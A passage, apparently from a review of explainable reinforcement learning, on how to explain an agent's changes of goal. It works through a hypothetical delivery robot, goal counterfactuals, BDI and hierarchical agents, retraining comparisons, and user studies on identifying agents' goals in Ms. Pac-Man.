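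When the disposition changes, the crowd affects the turn both by raising the number of bumps the robot expects and by switching the robot from urgent to cautious. The urgent robot would have turned left through the same crowd, so "because the left corridor was crowded" leaves out the decisive cause, the switch to cautious. An engineer who wants the robot to turn left more often could raise the limit of eight people, but she would not think of it unless the explanation included the switch.

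When a user's instruction changes the goal, the most important thing to include in the explanation is often who gave the instruction. The dispatcher knows that she marked the parcel urgent, but the people in the corridor don't. If the robot bumps into one of them, "it switched to urgent delivery" would suggest that the robot did this by itself, and the person would direct their complaint at the wrong party.

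Retraining differs from the other ways a goal can change because the new network may not contain any record of the old goal. The developers therefore have to explain the old goal themselves, using their notes and a saved copy of the old agent.

### An urgent order at the junction

Reward decomposition gave turning left 8 points for delivery and −5 for safety, and turning right 6 and −1. If *w* is the weight on safety, the totals are

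$$Q_w(\text{left})=8-5w\qquad\qquad Q_w(\text{right})=6-w$$

The cautious robot has a safety weight *w* of 1, so its totals are 3 for left and 5 for right, and it turns right. An urgent order cuts the weight to 0.25. The totals become 6.75 and 5.75, and the robot turns left. Its choice changes at *w* = 0.5, where the left total, 8 − 5*w*, equals the right total, 6 − *w*.

The screen could then read:

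> The dispatcher marked this parcel urgent at two o'clock, so the robot now gives safety a quarter of its usual weight. It took the short corridor despite the crowd. With the usual weight on safety, it would have turned right.

The last sentence of this explanation depends on the assumption that an urgent robot would drive the same way in the corridor as a cautious one. The four numbers include everything the robot does after the turn, and they came from a robot that stays cautious. Changing the weight only rescores that cautious behaviour by the urgent standard.

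If the numbers are accurate, the best urgent robot can expect at least 6.75 from turning left and 5.75 from turning right, because it could always copy the cautious one. It might do better. Suppose it can speed up in the long, empty corridor on the right, which raises the delivery part from 6 to 7.5 and worsens the safety part from −1 to −1.5. Turning right is then worth 7.5 − 0.25 × 1.5, or about 7.1. If the crowd on the left leaves no room to speed up, left stays at 6.75 and the best urgent robot still turns right. The developers can check this by running a policy trained for the urgent weights. Without that check, the calculation explains only what a robot does if it reweights its old estimates. Reweighting is a reasonable design for a quick change, but it may not produce the best urgent behaviour.

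### Goal counterfactuals

The same calculation works in the other direction. When somebody asks the cautious robot why it didn't turn left, it can answer with a goal counterfactual, saying that it would have turned left if safety had carried less than half its current weight.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. An agent took action *a* in state *s* while following goal *g*, and the explainee asks which other goal would have led it to take *a′*. If π(*s*, *g*) is the action the agent takes under a given goal, the task is to

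$$\text{find } g'\ \text{ such that }\ \pi(s,g')=a',\quad\text{given}\quad\pi(s,g)=a\neq a'$$

They define a parallel question for objectives, in which the goal stays fixed and the agent's preference between objectives varies. They also allow explanations of a whole plan or policy. Passengers are probably more likely to ask why a car took the ring road than why it turned its wheel by two degrees.

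Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a driverless taxi that takes a long route with a passenger on board. The taxi explains that it is collecting someone else, and that it would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger. They expect this to reassure the passenger but don't test it. The explanation gives the current goal and its effect on the route, but not who ordered the detour, which an annoyed passenger would probably ask next.

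Usually, more than one goal would have led to the other action. The robot would also turn left if it ignored safety altogether, but giving that as the explanation would suggest that only a reckless robot goes left. The closest alternative goal, here a weight just below 0.5, is more informative. The distance between two weights is easy to measure, but it is much harder to say whether "return to the charger" or "clear the corridor" is closer to "deliver the parcel". Gajcin and Dusparic list this as an open problem.

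They also point out that a goal may be easier or harder for the user to change than a feature of the surroundings. "If the corridor had been empty" and "if the parcel had been urgent" may both be true explanations at the junction. The woman can't empty the corridor, but she may be able to ask the dispatcher for an urgent delivery. A visitor can do neither, so the better explanation for him is the one he finds easier to understand.

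Advice about the future, such as "If you mark your next parcel urgent, the robot will turn left", needs separate treatment. Psychologists call this a prefactual. It can be false even when the corresponding counterfactual is true, because tomorrow's crowd may be twice as large and the robot may avoid it even with an urgent parcel.

### How a learned agent can have several goals

Whether a goal counterfactual can be computed depends on how the agent stores its goals. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy picks a subgoal and a low-level policy picks the actions to reach it. An explanation can therefore include the current subgoal at every step, and the previous one if the developers keep a log.

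Gajcin and Dusparic point out that an agent following one goal doesn't act on another. Recordings of the cautious robot therefore contain no left turns into a crowd, and they don't show what the urgent robot would have done. Multi-goal learning can remove this obstacle by training one network that takes the goal as an extra input. A developer can then give the network the same state with "urgent" in place of "cautious" and read off the action. This prediction is unreliable if the network wasn't trained on urgent deliveries in crowds.

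Weights can be an input too. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained a simulated truck to choose among eight actions on a three-lane highway, such as changing lane or keeping a two-second gap. The truck has three objectives, all in money. Safety is the income from arriving minus the cost of a collision, time is the driver's pay, and energy is the price of the electricity. The policy tries to maximise a weighted sum of the expected totals *V*:

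$$u=\sum_i w_i V_i\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_i w_i=1$$

An operator can change the weights to make the same network drive differently, without retraining. Pathare and colleagues focus on driving performance, not on explaining the driving to people. But their network estimates value separately for each of the three objectives, so a developer could build the same kind of comparison as for the two corridors.

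Their rule that weights add up to 1 also means that the same change can be described in two ways. When the delivery robot's weights go from 0.5 each to 0.8 for delivery and 0.2 for safety, "delivery now counts for more" and "safety now counts for less" are both accurate, but people in the corridor are unlikely to react to them in the same way. Describing the trade-off avoids this problem. Before the order, the robot would give up one point of delivery to gain more than one point of safety. Afterwards, it would do so only to gain more than four.

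In these designs, a person or a high-level policy sets the goal or the weights. Q-steering, an algorithm by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, lets the agent switch between conflicting objectives by itself. Dazeley and colleagues say that the agent's desire to switch often increases while it pursues one objective, until it changes to the other. Suppose the delivery robot works similarly and switches to urgent after four slow trips in a row. On the fifth trip it turns left, although the crowd, the parcel and the orders are the same as on the fourth. A method that explains actions by the camera images would find no difference between the two trips. The explanation has to include the robot's recent history, because that triggered the switch.

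### What researchers have explained since 2021

In a 2021 survey, Dazeley and colleagues found no attempts to explain a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour by its currently selected goal, and no examples of explaining a change of disposition. Later work fills part of this gap. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (2022) extends an existing explanation method to hierarchical agents. It also describes a system in which a high-level agent learns the order of a series of challenges and low-level agents solve them. The system's explanations come from reward decomposition.

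*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) explains each action that a system recommends by naming its subgoal. In the paper's cooking task, the subgoal is the meal that the action is for. An older technique lists every condition that the action helps to satisfy, so the reader may not know which one matters.

These methods mostly explain what an action is for, not why the goal has changed. Gajcin and Dusparic's definition covers part of the question of why a goal changed, but when they published it, the counterfactual methods they found for reinforcement learning still varied only features of the state. Learned agents now have what is needed to explain a goal change, but tested explanations of one are much harder to find.

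### Agents with explicit goals

Researchers have made more progress explaining agents that store their goals as readable statements. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs, its goals, and the plans it has committed to. People write the plans and the conditions for choosing them.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, explains such an agent's actions using a tree, with a goal at the top, alternative ways of reaching it below, and single actions at the ends. In his example, an agent wants coffee. It can go to the kitchen with a staff card, to Ann's office if she is in, or to a shop if it has money. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

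- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was out
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

To explain why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, the method finds where the two actions branch in the tree and drops the goals that both would have served. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. A goal explains a choice only if the alternative would not have served that goal. The filter turns this principle into a rule that a program can apply, whether or not the agent's goal can change.

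Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much the filter shortens explanations. Once the full explanation had more than about ten items, the typical contrastive one stopped getting longer. He then showed people six scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Each person saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none.

People trusted the system more after contrastive explanations than after full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale. But they preferred contrastive explanations in only two scenarios, preferred full ones in two others, and showed no clear preference in the remaining two. Neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff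 suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. The questions in his scenarios were about actions, and he mentions separate work by Jasinski and colleagues on why an agent selects one goal over another.

Other agents keep track of changes in their goals. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) describe a simulated boat that searches island coasts for tsunami survivors. Waves can knock rescued people back into the water. If the boat reaches its base with fewer people aboard than expected, it defers the goal of surveying the coasts, puts a new goal of finding the missing people on top of its stack, and returns to the survey afterwards. If an action fails, the boat stores which precondition did not hold, which expected effect did not occur, or which deadline it missed.

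Rizzo and colleagues designed these records to help the agent choose its next goal, but the records also contain nearly everything a user would need to understand why the goal changed. The deferred goal is the former one, the top of the stack is the current one, and the missing passengers triggered the change. With unlimited time, boats that went back took longer but saved many more people than boats that did not, as long as waves covered at least a tenth of the grid. A coastguard who sees a boat leave its search area half finished would want to know about this trade-off.

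In a second simulation, two drones have to survey areas by set deadlines. If one drone abandons a goal, a central controller can give that goal to the other. The drone that receives it changes course because of a failure elsewhere, so an explanation based only on that drone's own sensors would leave out the cause.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe how an agent could explain its behaviour to its operator. They imagine a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings. On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and heads for Waypoint C instead. If the operator asked why, the rover would answer that its sensors show an obstacle between A and B and that it must not collide with obstacles. It might add a picture so that the operator can check.

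This covers the trigger and the rule behind the switch, but the operator would still not know whether the rover will return to B or has dropped it. That matters if nobody else is measuring radiation there. The boat's records include this distinction, so a good explanation of a switch should also state what happens to the old goal.

Luckcuck and colleagues have not implemented their design. It includes a useful second function, a dry run. When an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain place, the agent tries out the instruction without moving. Trying out a different goal in the same way would produce a goal counterfactual.

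### How much of this carries over to learned policies

These explanations are easy to produce because the agent makes its decisions using readable statements of its goal and the conditions for changing it. In a learned policy, some of this information may be readable and some may be encoded in a network in a form that is hard to read.

A goal change that a user orders can be explained in almost the same way when the agent is a learning one. The dispatcher's order reaches the robot from outside, so ordinary software can record who sent it and when. Software can also record a change triggered by a threshold that developers wrote by hand. If the robot switches goals when there are more than eight people, the log can include the count and the limit, even if a neural network chooses every turn.

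If the robot learned when to switch, the log records that it moved from "urgent" to "cautious" but not why. Its developers could vary the situation and run the high-level policy again. If the robot still switches when the crowd is removed but doesn't when the parcel is removed, the switch depends on the parcel, not the crowd. This is slower than reading a rule and reveals only triggers that somebody thought to test. Subgoals that an agent discovers for itself may also lack names, so a developer who calls one "reach the lift" is guessing from the agent's behaviour.

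In a BDI agent, the statement "deliver cautiously" selects the cautious plans, whereas in a network "cautious" is a label on an input, and training determines how that input affects behaviour. The robot in the library could receive the cautious setting, log it correctly, and still drive into a silent crowd. Only tests can establish whether the robot pursues the goal that its log shows it received.

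### Comparing an agent before and after retraining

After retraining an agent, developers can explain the change by comparing the new policy with a saved copy of the old one. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a way to collect disagreement states, which are situations where the two policies choose different actions. The old policy controls the agent, and at every step a program checks what the new policy would have done. When the policies disagree, the program runs each one separately for a fixed number of steps and records where each ends up. It then returns control to the old policy and continues to the next disagreement.

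Suppose the developers retrain the delivery robot with a safety weight of 0.25. On night trips, the old and new versions always choose the same actions. At lunchtime they choose different actions at the junction, and 20 steps later the old version is alone in the long corridor while the new one is in the crowd and close to the desk. Two short clips of these lunchtime trips would show a building manager what the retraining changed, without any need to explain the weights.

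*I Don't Think So* (2021) found that summaries of such disagreements helped people pick the better of two agents. The agents didn't have to be versions of one another, so the result supports using the summaries after retraining but doesn't test that use directly.

The comparison misses places that only the new policy visits, because the old policy controls the robot. If the short corridor leads past a fire door that the old robot never encountered, the comparison could end before the door, so the developers should repeat it with the new policy in control. Some disagreements may also come from chance in training. The developers could estimate how many by retraining the robot on the unchanged reward with different random choices.

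A list of disagreements also doesn't show that the agent adopted the new goal. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training can persist after a second. The claim "We changed the reward, so the robot now puts speed first" is therefore a prediction, and the clips are evidence for or against it.

### Reasons that somebody makes up afterwards

An explanation of why an agent switched goals may sound plausible without being true. Sado and colleagues observe that post-hoc explanations, which a program produces after making a decision, may not reflect the reasoning behind it. The cooking system faces this risk because it searches for the subgoal that matches an action only after the decision. If chopping an onion would help make both the soup and the salad, the search may name the one that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

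The objection is weaker when the agent writes the record before it acts and the record affects what it does, as with the dispatcher's order and the boat's stack of goals. Even then, a true record can support a false explanation. Suppose the dispatcher lowers the safety weight from 1 to 0.6 and the robot turns right at the junction. At 0.6 the totals are 5 for left and 5.4 for right, but the robot would also have turned right at 1, so the change made no difference to the turn. The log still shows a change of goal just before the turn, and a program could easily join the two with "because".

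Developers can catch such errors by rerunning the decision with the former goal. If the action stays the same, the explanation should not cite the goal switch. They can also check whether the supposed trigger caused the switch by removing it and seeing whether the switch still happens. These tests don't require inspecting the network's internals, but they do require an agent that accepts a goal as an input or a saved copy of the earlier policy.

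### Too many switches to report

A robot that makes 40 deliveries a day, each with three subgoals, changes subgoal 120 times a day, and nobody wants a message for every change. Its disposition could also switch every few seconds if the number of people in the corridor wavers between eight and nine.

Dazeley and colleagues are concerned that explanations can overload people. They cite a study by Anderson of 124 non-experts, who understood an agent better when they received explanations of both its perception and its behaviour, but this took disproportionate mental effort. They propose a conversation in which the agent starts with the most general explanation and adds detail only while the person keeps asking. *Are We On The Same Page?* (2020) offers some support for this. In its experiments on human-robot teams, explanations arranged by level of detail improved task performance and reduced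 mental load.

Reporting the goal only on request doesn't help a person who doesn't know it has changed. The woman who knows the robot as cautious will not ask about its goal before stepping into the corridor. The robot therefore needs to announce some switches, and the rerun test can help choose which ones. It can just log a switch that doesn't change its next actions, but if a switch will send it into a crowd, it should alert people on the screen or with a sound before it moves.

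This filter needs care when changes are gradual. Suppose the dispatcher cuts the safety weight by 0.15 a week, from 1 to 0.85, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4. The first three cuts don't alter the turn at the junction, so nobody hears about them. After the fourth, the robot turns left, and a message about the latest change would mention only the cut from 0.55 to 0.4. But the woman last knew the robot when the weight was 1, so the explanation should use that as the former goal and tell her that safety now counts for less than half as much.

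## Whether explanations let people identify an agent's goal

A message like that helps the woman only if she can tell from it what the robot will do. Few researchers check this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a study with human participants.

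Many studies ask people how clear or satisfying they found an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these ratings measure what people like rather than what an explanation helps them do. They want researchers to give people tasks with right answers. A person debugging an agent could predict its next action, pick its goal from a list, name its next subgoal, or work out what would have to change for it to act differently. When people work alongside an agent, researchers could measure how much the team gets done and how often its members get in each other's way.

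It is easy to test whether people can predict an agent's next action, but such a test is of limited use when the agent takes thousands of actions to reach its goal. Subgoals are harder to test, and Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true subgoal. Researchers can check answers about the goal itself because they wrote the reward function and know which answer is correct.

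### Four agents in one game

Towers and colleagues call their test goal identification. They used Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which a character eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her. If she eats one of four energy pills, the ghosts turn blue for a while and she can eat them too. The researchers trained four agents on this game, each with a different reward function:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
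| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

They included the last goal to see whether people would recognise an aim that no sensible player would have.

They then recruited 100 people online, all native English speakers in North America or the UK. Each question showed a still from the game and an explanation of what one agent did there. The participant chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 1,600 answers in total:

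- a video of the same agent in a similar past situation
- a chart and short summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps
- the agent's next action, in words
- a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action

Towers reports the same study more fully in a doctoral thesis, including every combination of true and chosen goal. The middle columns below give the number of correct answers out of about 100, where guessing would produce 25.

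| Explanation | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

With videos, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of the four answers right, compared with nine with expected rewards, eight with the next action and five with saliency maps. Someone guessing all four answers would have about a 5% chance of getting at least three right.

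### What gave a goal away

Even with videos, people mistook the dot-eating agent for the one hunting pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly. Towers and colleagues attribute this to overlapping strategies. An agent clearing the maze of dots will presumably pick up pills on the way. The agent trying to lose a life was also confusing to watch. It normally heads for the ghosts, but it avoids them while they are blue because touching a blue ghost doesn't cost a life. In a clip from that period, it would look like an agent trying to survive.

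Expected rewards worked well for only one goal, "lose a life". It was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. When the true goal was one of the other three, participants rarely chose "lose a life". Of their 275 other answers, 89 (32%) were correct, about the same as guessing among three options, so they seem to have learned nothing from the charts beyond the sign.

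Yet the charts contained enough information to tell all four goals apart. The agent whose goal was to eat dots earned a reward every two or three steps, the one hunting pills and ghosts earned one every 20 to 30 steps, and the one trying to survive earned half a point at every step. Towers suspects that most participants lacked the technical knowledge to connect these patterns to the goals, and several said the charts were hard to interpret.

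The minus sign also came from how the researchers wrote the reward function, and the goal didn't require it. If they had given the fourth agent +1 for losing a life and nothing otherwise, with later rewards discounted, it would still have had a reason to hurry towards the ghosts, but its chart would have shown no negative rewards.

Participants' tendency to choose "survive" partly explains its high score in the next-action row. They chose it in 144 of the 400 answers in that row, and someone who chooses it 36% of the time regardless of the evidence will be right 36% of the time when it is the true goal. Knowing the next action often couldn't have helped participants identify the goal, because in nine of the 20 stills, agents with different goals had the same best action, much as the cautious and urgent delivery robots make the same turn in empty corridors.

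Towers and colleagues argue that people shown saliency maps consistently mistook each goal for a particular other one, because the network relied on different features than they expected. The counts don't establish this, since a chi-squared test gives a probability of about 0.2 that choices unrelated to the true goal would vary at least this much from goal to goal.

A simpler reason these maps would fail is that they can show that a ghost influenced the agent's move, but not whether the agent was approaching or avoiding it. In an earlier Pac-Man experiment, reported in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants judged whether saliency maps matched a clip they had just watched. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second. People can therefore learn to match a map to a scene, but doing so doesn't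 require knowing what the agent is trying to do.

### Confidence and felt understanding

Participants in the goal identification study said they were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers. They were right in 38% of those, compared with 31% of the rest. Nearly all of this difference came from the videos, where confident answers were right 57% of the time and the others 46%. For the other three kinds of explanation combined, the figures were 29% and 28%, so confidence barely predicted whether an answer was right. When the explanation was the agent's next action, the 48 very confident answers were right 21% of the time.

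More confident participants were not much more accurate either. Towers reports a correlation of 0.159 between participants' average confidence and their accuracy, so confidence accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in accuracy.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. Videos scored 3.56 and a few words about the next action scored 3.50, although accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the next action. Expected rewards scored lowest, at 3.01, despite producing the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and how easy or understandable participants considered the explanations.

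According to Towers and colleagues, participants in two 2023 studies performed poorly while feeling confident. In the study by Septon and colleagues, people had to choose the better of two agents, and in the one by Huber and colleagues, they had to identify the sources of reward that mattered most to an agent. Gyevnar and Towers warn that an explanation which leaves people with strong but false beliefs can mislead them more than no explanation would.

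### What the test can establish

The goal identification study had no condition without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including such a condition in every study, but accept that a description of the agent's next action can sometimes replace it, and Towers uses that description as a baseline. Participants' accuracy was about 24 percentage points higher with videos than with this baseline, and about six points higher with expected rewards.

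The missing condition matters less for accuracy than for confidence. Each of the 20 stills appeared with all four agents, so a still alone contained no information about the goal. People who saw only the stills would have averaged about 25%, whatever they believed about the game. Towers and colleagues write that the explanations caused people to overestimate their ability, but participants might have been just as overconfident if they had seen only the stills.

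Comparing the video method with randomly chosen clips would be more informative. The method shows participants clips of past situations that resemble the agent's current one, but simply watching the agent play may have helped them. If random clips worked as well, the result would support watching agents in general, not this way of choosing clips.

Dazeley and colleagues assume that people can learn a preset goal by watching. Here, participants watched an agent, chose from only four possible goals, and were still wrong nearly half the time. Identifying one of four equally likely goals takes two bits of information, but the answers participants gave after watching a video carried only about 0.36 bits. However, the clips were short, and one participant complained that they were not long enough to judge the goal. Each question also covered only one situation, while someone who shares a building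 with a robot sees it in many.

People may also do better if they can decide what to watch. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets a user ask for clips by specifying how they begin and end and what happens in between. A user can ask to see a simulated car move from lane 1 to lane 4, then narrow the request to clips where the car stays behind another vehicle throughout. In a debugging task for people with some knowledge of AI, participants who used the system did better than those who had a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour, and they formed and tested their own hypotheses. With such a tool, the night-shift cleaner could ask for clips of the delivery robot at a crowded junction.

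Choosing from a list of four goals is easier than identifying a goal in most real cases, where there is no list. The test also marks answers against the goal the researchers specified, which may not be the goal the agent learned. In the same test on the CoinRun agent, a participant who correctly saw that it was heading right would be marked wrong, while one who answered "get the coin" would be marked right. Towers and colleagues did watch their agents play and noticed occasional poor moves, which they suggest may have made the goals harder to recognise.

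The scores may also understate what careful people can do. The survey had no attention checks after its opening comprehension questions, and most participants spent between three and six minutes on all 16 goal questions. Nearly everyone who took more than eight minutes scored above 35%. The 39 people with AI experience averaged 33.0% and the other 61 averaged 36.2%, so experience didn't seem to help. Towers cautions that people may treat a video game more playfully than a robot or a medical system, so it is unknown how well these results carry over to such systems. The goals were fixed throughout, so the study didn't test whether people notice when a goal changes.

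### Goals that observers add

People attribute goals to an agent from its behaviour without being given a list to choose from. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), nine people watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake and said aloud what they thought was going on. They talked about its goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. One inferred goal was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward function didn't include safety.

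In a second study, 34 people watched a cleaning robot learn to cross a room and a robot arm learn to push a box of medication across a table. They had already read a description of each robot's objectives and rewards. The arm earned reward for getting the box closer to the target, with a large bonus for delivering it. Participants still thought it had other goals, such as placing the box safely for the patient or finding out how far it could reach.

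These additions may be accurate. If an arm has learned to push gently, "it is trying not to knock the box off the table" may describe its behaviour well even though nobody wrote a reward for gentleness. The questionnaire encouraged such answers by asking what goals the robot had. Since everyone read the description, the study can't show how much it helped, but it does show that people can know the official goal and still add to it. A visitor who reads that the delivery robot avoids bumping into people might assume that it will also stop if someone falls.

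### Explanations when people already know the goal

In the kitchen trial by Singh and colleagues, all participants knew that the agent was trying to make coffee. Both groups watched it fail and saw four snapshots of the attempt, but only one group also saw the generated pictures. Participants then had to identify what somebody had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

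| Change to the kitchen | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Essential object removed | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

This is good evidence that an explanation can help people who already know the goal. They didn't know how the state of the kitchen was connected to the agent's behaviour. The result doesn't show that people could have worked out the goal from the pictures, because nobody asked them to.

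The group with pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the other group. Higher trust is a doubtful benefit, because the agents were designed to be brittle and participants had just watched four failures. It would be a benefit if people had learned when to rely on an agent, but a general trust rating doesn't distinguish this from trusting the agent more in every situation.

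Dazeley and colleagues take their example of explanations that overload people from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). That study tested how well people understood an agent in a simple strategy game when they were shown saliency maps, bars showing the types of reward the agent expected, or both. Only the two together produced a statistically significant improvement over the control group. Singh and colleagues' participants had a simpler task, which may be why they reported less effort. They could compare two pictures of the same kitchen and look for the difference.

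### Testing a stated or changed goal

A goal identification test can't fairly assess the simplest explanation, which is to tell people the goal. Anyone who read "This agent is trying to lose a life" would pick the right answer, so the test would measure only reading comprehension. Gyevnar and Towers acknowledge that the test limits how much an explanation can say about the goal.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring what people do with an explanation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm tells a person which feature of its reward it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations. The researchers then train a reward function on the demonstrations and measure how well it recovers the intended behaviour. An explanation in such a test can reveal the goal completely, because the person still has to act on it.

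None of the experiments described here told one group the agent's goal and withheld it from another, compared explanations that cite goals with explanations that cite beliefs, or changed an agent's goal partway through. An experiment with the robot at the junction could do all three. One group would read what the robot detects ("the left corridor is crowded"), a second its goal, and a third both. Participants would predict each turn before seeing it. Halfway through, the dispatcher would mark the parcels urgent, and the robot would start turning left into crowds it used to avoid.

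People who read only about the crowd would probably get the first urgent turn wrong, because their message would not have changed. The interesting results would be how many trips they needed to catch up by watching, and how many people in the other groups read "urgent" and still predicted a right turn. If half of one group and three quarters of another predicted a turn correctly, the experiment would need only about 58 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.
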